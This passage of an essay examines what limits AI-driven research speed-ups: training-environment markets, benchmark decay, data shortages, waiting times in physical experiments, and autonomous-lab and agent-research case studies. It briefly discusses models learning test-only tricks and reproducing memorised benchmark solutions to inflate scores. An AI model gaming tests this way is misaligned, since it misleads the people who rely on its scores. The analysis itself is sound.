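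### Prices and the size of the market

Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software work. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack may cost $300,000, though it can support many tasks. A laboratory that wants to keep an environment from its competitors pays four or five times the ordinary price.

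Running a task can cost as much as buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run. If a laboratory uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells environments and uses this figure to argue against buying cheap ones, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Even at a fifth of that token price, the total would be $480, which is still within the range of prices for buying a task.

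Estimates of total spending differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the prices above, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. But Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and projected that laboratories' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Wing VC looked at suppliers of programming and computer-use environments, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic may also never spend the amount it discussed privately.

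The wider market for training data is easier to estimate. Will Depue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that laboratories spend about $7 billion a year with data companies, not counting the data work they do themselves. He expects this to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which means spending would have to nearly double every year. Environments are a growing part of this market. According to Inc. Russia, Scale AI, a large data company, said in February 2026 that almost half of its new training-data projects included them. Deeptune, which simulates the work of accountants and support staff, raised $43 million in March (Fortune, 2026), and its larger competitor Mercor bought it in July (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026).

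Even so, laboratories spend far more on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. A laboratory could therefore pay for many more environments if good ones were available. Their interviewees said the main difficulty was keeping quality high while producing more. Experts are not especially hard to find, but someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't getting a language model to do it.

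### How much AI already builds

AI systems can already produce environments in bulk. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an automatic method that generated 1,000 environments as programs backed by databases. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, in which separate AI agents set up the software, write the tests and write the problem statement. In another system, CLI-Gym, agents break a working computer system to create repair tasks. Breaking a system is usually easier than repairing it, and the original working version shows that a solution exists.

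*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to AI research. A capable model proposes machine-learning projects based on real datasets, tries to run them, corrects its mistakes and discards projects that don't make sense. Other models then train on successful attempts. No one labels anything, although people collected the datasets.

It also matters how much of a task comes from the environment and how much from the model. In *EnvLunch*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to analyse data by working with databases. Before the main training, some models practised on tasks that came directly from the databases, with no written descriptions. Models without this practice needed 8 to 32 times as many labelled examples to match the accuracy that the others reached with their smallest set. Practice on tasks that the model wrote for itself about the same databases helped less. The databases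 evidently supplied useful structure that the model's own questions captured less well.

These successes come mostly from programming, databases and other work that a computer can check. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, says that a shortage of human expertise severely limits the production of environments, and warns that companies that go too fast will "just produce slop". His company builds environments that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, and few people are good enough at such attacks to design the tasks.

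Mercor, which recruits human experts, now spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). This suggests that AI does much of the work there. But the salary figure may exclude payments to outside experts, and some of the AI spending may be for testing tasks rather than writing them.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that AI will help people build mediocre environments well before it can build excellent ones alone. On this view, the benefits to laboratories arrive gradually rather than in a sudden speed-up, and some are already part of the current rate of progress.

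### How tests wear out

Laboratories also need tests to check whether training has worked. A test can use the same kind of task as an RL environment, but the laboratory uses the result to choose between models rather than to train one. Mechanize says laboratories pay more per test case than per training task because researchers have little time and need results they can trust.

Choosing a model by its test score is subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance makes each score vary with a standard deviation of two points. The best score of the 20 will be about 3.7 points too high on average. If the laboratory picks that version, it will report a higher score without having a better model. The problem is worse if some versions have learnt tricks that help only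 on the test, because the laboratory will tend to choose those versions.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. In each problem, a model must fix a bug or add a feature in an existing program, and automatic tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

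The flawed problems found in the audit make up at least 16% of the benchmark. For a model that fails all of them, they account for about 27% of its failures if it scores 40% and about 82% if it scores 80%. Beyond that point, the easiest way to raise the score may be to reproduce the published solutions from memory or guess what the faulty tests require. A benchmark can therefore become misleading as models improve, even if nobody changes it.

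Tests can also accept work that they should reject. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites a finding that maintainers of the programs in SWE-bench would refuse almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Maintainers also refuse working code that is untidy or hard to maintain, so the finding doesn't show that almost half of the solutions fail to work. To interpret the figure, we would also need to know how often maintainers refuse code written by people. But training a model only to pass such tests doesn't reward the qualities that the tests leave out.

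Tests that are no longer useful can be replaced, but this takes work. Jerry Wu, whose company Halluminate builds environments for financial work, estimates that environments must become twice as difficult every six to eight months to remain useful for the best models. At that rate, they would be 8 to 16 times as difficult after two years. Wu has a financial interest in this estimate, and "twice as difficult" has no agreed meaning, but falling prices would also suggest that environments become less useful over time. ChinaTalk reports that an environment loses value as models improve, which encourages its maker to sell it to as many customers as possible while it is still useful.

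### The Goodhart Singularity

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, builds a broader argument on these difficulties. He grants that AI may automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce a system far better than people at nearly everything. His argument has four premises:

1. An AI system becomes good at most kinds of work only by practising them.
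2. Most kinds of work leave no record of the steps involved.
3. Better sample efficiency cannot help where no data exist.
4. Simulation cannot fill the gap, because laboratories cannot judge success at work they don't understand, and because a market reveals what people want only when they make choices.

Reed concludes that such broad ability will require AI companies to put their models to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive. He says a laboratory that kept its models inside a data centre would get a "Goodhart Singularity", in which test scores soared without a matching gain in usefulness. He warns that he makes his claims boldly and often flippantly, and he calls part of the argument a guess.

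Reed supports the first premise by pointing to how companies build environments. Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness. If practice in one environment made a model better at everything, this work would hardly be worthwhile. But skills partly carry over, as they did from programs to mathematics in Absolute Zero. The premise is too strong if it means that a model needs separate practice for every job, though a model probably needs some practice that resembles the job.

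The second premise is the most persuasive. Public text contains plenty of advice about negotiation, but few complete records of negotiations that show what each side knew and how each offer changed the outcome. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is unusual because the text is the work itself, and programmers have published enormous amounts of code, often with a history of every change. Depue similarly writes that much of what companies know exists only in people's heads or in private files. He thinks present methods would be enough to automate most office work if laboratories had the data.

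The third premise is true when there is no relevant data, because even a much more efficient learner would have nothing to learn from. It doesn't apply when there is a little. A learner that became 1,000 times more efficient would learn as much from 50 hours of recorded negotiations as a present model does from 50,000. Much of Reed's case therefore depends on how often there is really no data, and on how hard it would be to collect a little.

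The data-processing inequality supports part of the fourth premise, because it implies that a simulation of customers cannot contain more information about real customers than its makers had. Reed adds that some preferences do not exist until people face a choice, an idea he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. But a company can often predict much of what new customers will want from what earlier customers bought. The inequality implies that a laboratory cannot learn the remaining preferences without asking or observing people, though a few weeks of sales might be enough.

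Reed anticipates the reply that an AI system could invent an excellent way of learning inside the data centre and then learn everything else quickly after it leaves. He doubts that a laboratory could tell which learning methods were best without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

### Forethought's account of data shortages

That reply is central to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change the world. The essay considers a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data alone make progress accelerate while the stock of computer hardware stays fixed. It distinguishes several kinds of data shortage:

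| Shortage | What the laboratory needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data like the data it has | More programming environments of the same difficulty |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of the same skills | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems |
| Coverage | Data on skills that its data do not show at all | Records of people operating factory machines |

Forethought accepts that shortages could delay the automation of AI research in the first place. There is a lot of code to learn from but much less material that shows good judgement about which experiments to run. If training in one environment continues to carry over poorly to others, laboratories may have to build environments for most of the varied tasks AI research involves.

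Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to matter much once AI can do the research. Progress in software means getting the same ability from less computing and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Forethought worries more about the data's quality and coverage.

Forethought calls the concern about quality the "human-quality ceiling". Below the ceiling, a laboratory can get better data by finding people who already have the skill. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to train on. Above the ceiling, nobody can demonstrate the skill, so AI must produce better examples than any that exist. A model might do this by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on its best answer, much as AlphaZero learns from its own search. People or AI can also set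 problems that they can't solve but whose solutions they can check.

Forethought admits that this could make forecasts of rapid progress too optimistic. Much of what researchers count as better algorithms may be better data, and much of that data came from people. Forethought suspects that the effect is small, since data in many areas are already close to the ceiling and progress may not have slowed. This is only weak reassurance, because laboratories near the ceiling can still hire experts, and their recent progress doesn't show how well they would do without them.

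New discoveries lack coverage because little has been written about them yet. Today's models understand the transformer, the network design most of them use, partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement for the transformer, no such material will exist. Adding one AI-written paper to the training data would not help much, because current models need to see an idea used in many different ways. A model could therefore match human researchers on old techniques but fall behind them on its own inventions. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax".

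A laboratory could offset this handicap by generating many worked examples of the new technique, or by making models learn more from each example. Both take effort and computing power. Forethought argues that such handicaps slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. It would be surprised if they more than doubled the time an intelligence explosion takes, though this is a judgement and not a calculated result.

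A reader commenting in Forethought's newsletter raises the more serious possibility that good research judgement at the edge of a moving field may require learning from very few examples. If so, an intelligence explosion might not be able to start until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Forethought thinks AI could match people at research earlier, by making up for slow learning with speed and many copies. Whether it could depends on how much research a system can do without a researcher's ability to learn from a few results, which nobody has tested directly.

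### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Forethought answers sceptics like Reed by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can master either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved among hunters, yet people can learn string theory. Forethought infers that an efficient learning algorithm developed in a data centre would probably work on real jobs too.

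The distinction is correct and answers one common objection, because a model's failure at an unfamiliar job does not show that its training method would fail there. But each example supports a weaker claim than the one Forethought needs.

AlphaZero's success in both chess and Go shows that its algorithm can cope with different rules, although it had to train from scratch on millions of games for each. Both games have exact rules, a clear result and a perfect simulator, so this success doesn't show that the algorithm can manage without those features. A sales negotiation, for example, has no simulator that shows how the customer would have reacted to a different offer, and the seller cannot repeat it a million times.

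The transformer is better evidence because text and photographs have less in common than two board games. But a design that can learn from a new kind of data may still need a lot of it. When Google researchers trained transformers on images in 2020, the networks did slightly worse than older designs when trained on about 1.3 million images and overtook them only with much larger collections, of up to 300 million. The transformer had to learn useful assumptions about images that were built into the older designs. Forethought's argument requires high sample efficiency to transfer, but here the design transferred and needed more data.

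People are the best example of efficient learning that works in many fields. But human learning evolved in the physical world, among other people, and we later applied it to abstract subjects. An algorithm developed on simulated tasks would have to transfer from simulations to the physical and social world. It might rely on the quick, clear feedback that most simulations provide and do badly when feedback is late or ambiguous.

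Forethought's best reply is that laboratories, unlike evolution, can look for transfer deliberately. They could develop an algorithm on programming and mathematics, test it on computer games, accounting software and a few real jobs, and change it until it worked on all of them. This would expose many hidden weaknesses. But if researchers kept testing on the same jobs, they would gradually fit the algorithm to them, so they would need new jobs for the final test.

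A laboratory would not need many real jobs to test a learning algorithm. An algorithm that fails at a quarter of all jobs has only about a 6% chance of succeeding at all ten jobs chosen at random. With 60 random jobs, even an algorithm that fails at only 5% of all jobs would fail at least one about 95% of the time. This answers much of Reed's objection about choosing between learning methods, because a laboratory could make the choice with a modest amount of outside evidence. However, someone must be able to tell whether the AI did each job well, and for some jobs this takes years.

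Self-driving cars show how slow real tests can be. In a case study described in Transformer's article, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that these cars improved through repeated practice, much as AlphaZero did, but took decades instead of hours. Developers could not let a car crash millions of times to find out what works. A more efficient learner would need fewer miles, but its developers would still have to show that it was safe.

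### Learning the rest of the economy's work

Even a perfect learning algorithm needs information about each job. Forethought agrees, and expects that after a software intelligence explosion AI will at first lack data on most real work, but will need no more of it than a person does. AI might reach that efficiency through better training methods, or by learning on the job and keeping new ideas in its working memory. It could also expand a few real examples into many synthetic ones, or laboratories could search for an entirely different approach. Forethought is unsure that training from scratch will become efficient enough, so its expectation depends on at least one of the other routes working.

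It then calculates how quickly people could supply the data if everyone cooperated. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. Doing this for 1,000 occupations would take a million people. Jobs that only one person does would take longer, because AI would have to follow that person around.

Reed is less optimistic about such recordings. In an interview with Transformer, he imagined every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He suspects that the first months of recordings would not be enough and that researchers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. McIntyre also thinks that recordings of experts at work are probably too disorganised for present training methods. Forethought assumes that better learning algorithms will be able to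 use messy data, as human apprentices do, so this disagreement again depends on whether such algorithms are developed.

Companies may also refuse to cooperate. A firm's private knowledge may keep it ahead of its competitors, and AI companies currently attract business customers by promising not to train on their data. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its shopping site and sued Perplexity, an AI company, over an agent that shops there. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay a firm more for its data than the data is worth to the firm, or train a separate model that only that firm may use. The separate model would protect the firm's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than if firms pooled their data.

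A high price may not be enough to buy data when several firms each hold part of what is needed. Forethought imagines a sandwich industry with three companies that each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, and $4 of that goes to the company that held out, because it has the only missing piece. When all three sell, at least one of them gets $3 or less, so that company would do better by holding out. The companies could therefore fail to agree on a deal that would make all of them richer.

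Forethought still guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because a firm that refused would struggle once a competitor had adopted AI. This is plausible for work whose results appear within days, such as bookkeeping or customer support. For slower work, 300 years of combined experience can be misleading, because no single recording lasts longer than four months. Recordings of a thousand surgeons could show an AI system how to perform an operation, but not how the patients are doing five years later.

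## Experiments that take time and equipment

Plenty of information arrives only as fast as some physical process runs. Learning how patients are doing five years after an operation, for example, takes at least five years. An *E. coli* bacterium divides about every 20 minutes at best, so one cell can become a million in about seven hours. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, so the same growth takes nearly three weeks. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory because it goes through hundreds of steps in order, and an engineer who changes an early step may have to wait that long to test a finished chip.

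Large training runs are also hard to shorten, because a model learns through a long series of updates, each of which starts from the result of the one before. Adding chips speeds up each update only to a point, and the largest runs still take months.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Let w be the share of a research cycle that consists of waiting nobody can shorten, and suppose everything else becomes s times faster. Then

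overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

An experimental cycle might take 100 days, with 20 days of waiting and 80 days of planning, building and analysis. If that work becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.8 days. The cycle then takes 20.8 days, so it is only 4.8 times as fast. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

| Share of the cycle spent waiting | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instantaneous |
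|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

Once the work takes 0.8 days, waiting makes up 96% of the cycle. Cutting the wait from 20 days to 10 would then nearly double the speed again, to 9.3 times the original. A laboratory with very fast thinkers would therefore put much of its effort into shortening the waits, and the limit on its speed depends on how much it can shorten them.

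### Thinkism and a reply

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he responds to a scenario in which a superhuman AI solves protein folding in a few hours and emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later, it receives the parts of a tiny machine that can build more advanced machines. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appears.

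Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything already published, because the necessary experiments have not been done yet. Those experiments take days, months or years, and thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism. He also claims that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. This is too strong, since they might find something that others had missed in old collider data. Kelly's argument works well against a transformation within days, but it does little to rule out one that takes ten years, because he never estimates how much of research consists of waiting, and he himself hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly.

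The futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list which bottleneck would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and his candidates included experiments, economic growth, investment, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, replied that none of these was likely to prevent an explosion. They expected governments and companies to invest heavily in any AI that came close to human level. An AI whose software proved too complicated to improve could move to faster hardware. Bandwidth and the speed of light would not be tight limits at first, because neurons send signals only about once a millisecond and electronics can do so far more often.

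They argue that a wait may look unavoidable only because nobody has thought of a quicker test. For example, a researcher waiting for a silicon crystal to grow might get the same information from a clever experiment on a tiny sample. They also argue that research today is clearly short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if it had reached the limit on the speed of experiments at the same time. They write that companies complain about the cost of research staff, not about the slowness of nature.

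The first point is sound, though we can't tell in advance how often it will apply. The second doesn't work, because two things can slow a project at once without any coincidence. In the 100-day cycle, more or better scientists would help a great deal at first, but the 20 days of waiting would still limit the speedup to fivefold. Drug companies do complain about slow trials, and both the United States and the European Union extend drug patents to make up for some of the time lost.

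Loosemore and Goertzel argue that AI could reach 1,000 times human ability, which they say might bring 1,000 years of new science in one year. For research to go 1,000 times faster, unavoidable waiting would have to take less than 0.1% of the time a project takes now, or under nine hours for a year-long project. They acknowledge that their figure assumes physical experiments don't become a significant factor. Their answer about software also depends on experiments, because it relies on faster hardware, which has to be manufactured.

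### The marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, another pilot adds little. Amodei suggests asking in the same way how much additional intelligence would help with a given task, and what else would then be in short supply. He lists five such things:

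- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and hardware
- data, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than they can test
- predictability, since even a very capable AI could see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system
- human constraints, such as laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits
- the laws of physics

He thinks several of these limits will loosen over time, because intelligence can help design better instruments or faster kinds of trial. For biology, he guesses that powerful AI would make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and some will go wrong the first time.

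His main evidence is that the same few people often make the important discoveries, and that many of these could have come years earlier. Biologists have known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Part of that time was a wait for data, which makes the example less clear. In 2005 researchers found that parts of CRISPR matched the DNA of viruses, which they could do only once databases held enough virus genomes. They then needed an experiment in 2007 to confirm that CRISPR protected bacteria.

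Amodei's tenfold figure is consistent with the limit that waiting places on a single chain of experiments, because ten times as many independent projects could produce ten times as many discoveries a year even if none finished sooner. They would also need roughly ten times as much laboratory equipment, unless AI found ways to use the equipment better.

Amodei rightly points out that clinical trials are often slow because the drugs barely work. Suppose half of all patients recover without a drug. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group. If the drug raises recovery to 90%, about 17 in each group are enough. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks a year from start to finish is realistic for a very effective drug. But a trial that measures whether patients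 are alive after ten years still needs ten years of follow-up, however well the drug works.

A series of tweets quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion makes the more sceptical claim that intelligence itself has an upper bound. The tweets compare raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. Estimating a coin's bias does have such a bound, because nobody can do better than count how many flips land heads. But we can conclude little about research from this unless we know how close human scientists are to making the best use of their evidence.

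### Running experiments in parallel

A laboratory can run independent experiments side by side, so its minimum time depends on how many rounds it needs and how long each takes. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this on a large scale, as Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to a robotic laboratory in Boston and asked it to find a cheaper way of making proteins without living cells. The method mixes DNA with the machinery from inside broken-up bacteria (the lysate), plus salts, sugars and other ingredients. Each round went as follows:

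1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, each plate testing 78 mixtures four times.
2. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out.
3. The robots mixed the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours, and measured how much of a glowing green test protein had formed.
4. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round.

Over six rounds and six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates.) The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

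Testing one mixture at a time would have taken 67 years for the 20-hour waits alone. With the mixtures in each of the six rounds tested in parallel, the waits need take only about five days, less than 3% of the six months. Growing bacteria for the lysate and getting new ingredients also take time, so the true minimum was higher. Still, most of the six months probably went on work that better organisation or more robots could have shortened, so biology was far from being the main limit on speed.

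The experiment is weaker evidence about how much GPT-5 contributed. After the third round, people switched to a better DNA template, improved the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the previous record. Costs fell sharply in the next round, but it is unclear how much each change contributed. The $698 figure also comes from another group's published results, so some of the saving may reflect better lysate. OpenAI notes that the experiment tested only one protein and one production system, and that people still had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedures.

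### Choosing better experiments

GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 ingredients that were not on the original list. Before it had seen the record-holding paper, it recommended several that the paper had found important, such as cheap building blocks that the mixture can convert into expensive ones. A system with enough knowledge of chemistry can skip many experiments that a blind search would have to run.

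Anthropic reported a similar result in August 2026. Its Claude models designed small proteins that stick to chosen target molecules, and according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), they succeeded for 14 of 15 targets. Adaptyv, which tested the designs in its automated laboratory, says Claude matched or beat human experts on many of the tasks. Adaptyv sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from enthusiasm about AI-designed proteins. The 14-of-15 figure also omits how many designs failed, which determines how much laboratory work a good designer saves.

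AI can speed up the analysis too. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, a Claude model took about 20 minutes to analyse a contract laboratory's raw files and found a purity of 96.4%, close to the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%. Anthropic adds that most recent discoveries by AI have come in fields such as mathematics, where checking is relatively fast.

### Small-scale proxies

A researcher can measure something smaller or quicker that predicts the result that matters, instead of waiting for that result. GPT-5's experiments used tiny wells as an imperfect proxy for larger containers. The $422 mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in two-millilitre tubes but only 0.29 in the wells, probably because less oxygen reached it there. Of the six best mixtures, it was the cheapest in tubes and had the lowest yield in the wells. A search that kept only the mixtures that did best in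 the wells could have discarded it. Smith and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a varied set of good mixtures to test again in larger containers.

AI researchers rely heavily on small training runs to predict the results of large ones. To derive the Chinchilla scaling law, DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. From these it predicted that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on more text would outperform its existing 280-billion-parameter model with the same amount of computing, and it did. But some methods that help small models do nothing for large ones, so developers still need some runs at full scale. Estimates vary widely on how far extra research labour could replace such computing experiments.

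Proxies in medicine can be dangerously wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming this would prevent deaths. A large trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo. Amodei hopes for a reliable early measure of human ageing, because without one, testing an anti-ageing drug could take decades. But someone would first have to show that changes in the measure lead to longer lives, and at least the first such check would be slow.

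### Simulation

Kelly objects that checking a simulation against reality takes real time. This is right, but a laboratory doesn't have to repeat the check every time it uses the simulation. If a simulation replaces 60 month-long experiments that would have to run one after another, the work takes little more than one year instead of five, even if checking the simulation takes a year. However, the check covers only conditions similar to those tested, and an AI searching for the best result may find conditions where the simulation is wrong.

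Simulations can also be slower than reality. A standard simulation of a protein's atoms advances about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second) per step. Simulating one millisecond therefore takes about 500 billion steps, and many proteins take longer than a millisecond to fold.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment often means growing a crystal of the protein and measuring how it scatters X-rays, which can take months or years. Since 1971, scientists have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It began with seven structures and held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on it.

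AlphaFold also uses the amino-acid sequences of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they are probably close together in the folded shape. Sequences are much easier to obtain than structures, so there were far more of them. DeepMind then added a form of self-training. An early version predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the researchers trained the final version on the confident predictions along with the real structures, which provided a constant external signal.

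In a 2020 competition, after weeks of training, AlphaFold predicted protein structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet published. Its typical accuracy was close to that of an experiment. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over 1,000 times the number in the archive of experimental structures.

Amodei cites AlphaFold as evidence that AI can solve problems that decades of careful physical modelling had not. It is good evidence of that, but AlphaFold's quick success came after other people had spent half a century determining protein structures by experiment. The 170,000 structures used to train it cost about $17 billion, based on a common estimate of $100,000 each. The CASP competition also helped by giving researchers a regular and reliable test of their methods.

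AlphaFold is less reliable where the archives hold less relevant data, as they do for proteins with few known relatives. Many other questions in biology have no comparable archive. Amodei himself says that biologists usually lack clean data that isolate one effect from thousands of others. So existing data can remove decades of waiting, but only in fields where someone has collected the right kind.

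The data also have to be easy to use. In a post about AI agents in biology, Anthropic warns that an agent can mistake a partial genome for a complete one or miss records because different databases label them inconsistently.

### A disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic used this approach to search existing DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), it announced that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 for closer study. Anthropic says this would take an expert weeks or months.

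One agent noticed an unusual gene of this kind in large viruses that infect bacteria. Next to it were a second gene and a series of repeated DNA segments, each about 200 letters long, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The agents also found data from other researchers' earlier experiment showing that infected bacteria produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

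Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, he came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He says his group identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by analysing the same data from the infection experiment. The group had not published this work, but it had used Claude extensively and given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes.

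Mestre suspects that later versions of Claude were trained partly on his material, though he accepts that it could be a coincidence. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others already knew of Mestre's enzymes. NDTV notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the group's work. Mestre's account makes it very doubtful that the discovery was new, but does not settle whether Claude made it independently.

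Even by Anthropic's account, the agents worked with data that other people had collected, and Anthropic's human scientists ran all the new laboratory experiments. The agents greatly shortened the search, but the search may be a small part of the project. If a project normally takes two months of searching and then two years of laboratory work, finishing the search in a day shortens the project by only about 8%.

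### Agents with time and money to spare

Sometimes a system has all the outside input it needs and still fails. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the kind a model was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credit for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's attempt as a conference reviewer would.

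The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical fault themselves. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, then abandoned them after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a handful of signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work.

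Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Automated reviewers also pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents needed to start again with a better design, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. An attempt at one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models. But a larger budget or faster experiments would probably not have made these attempts succeed, since the agents did not use what they had. They lacked the judgement to see that a result was too weak and that another experiment was worth running. An agent with better judgement would run more experiments, and would be more likely to have to wait for results.

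## What outside limits do to the speed of capability gains

How much a laboratory loses by waiting for results depends on how strongly its improvements speed up its own research. Economists model this kind of feedback with equations they first developed to describe technological progress in general. These equations also show what happens when AI makes research labour abundant but experiments, data or computing power stay scarce.

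### Feedback and diminishing returns

Let A stand for the quality of a laboratory's software, measured so that A doubles when the laboratory needs half as much computing to train an equally capable model. A common equation for progress is

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ

R is the research input, and θ sets the overall speed. λ is at most 1, and usually less because people working in parallel duplicate some of the same work. φ measures how earlier progress affects later progress. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the one before, since the easiest ideas have already been found.

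We can combine λ and φ into a single feedback parameter:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

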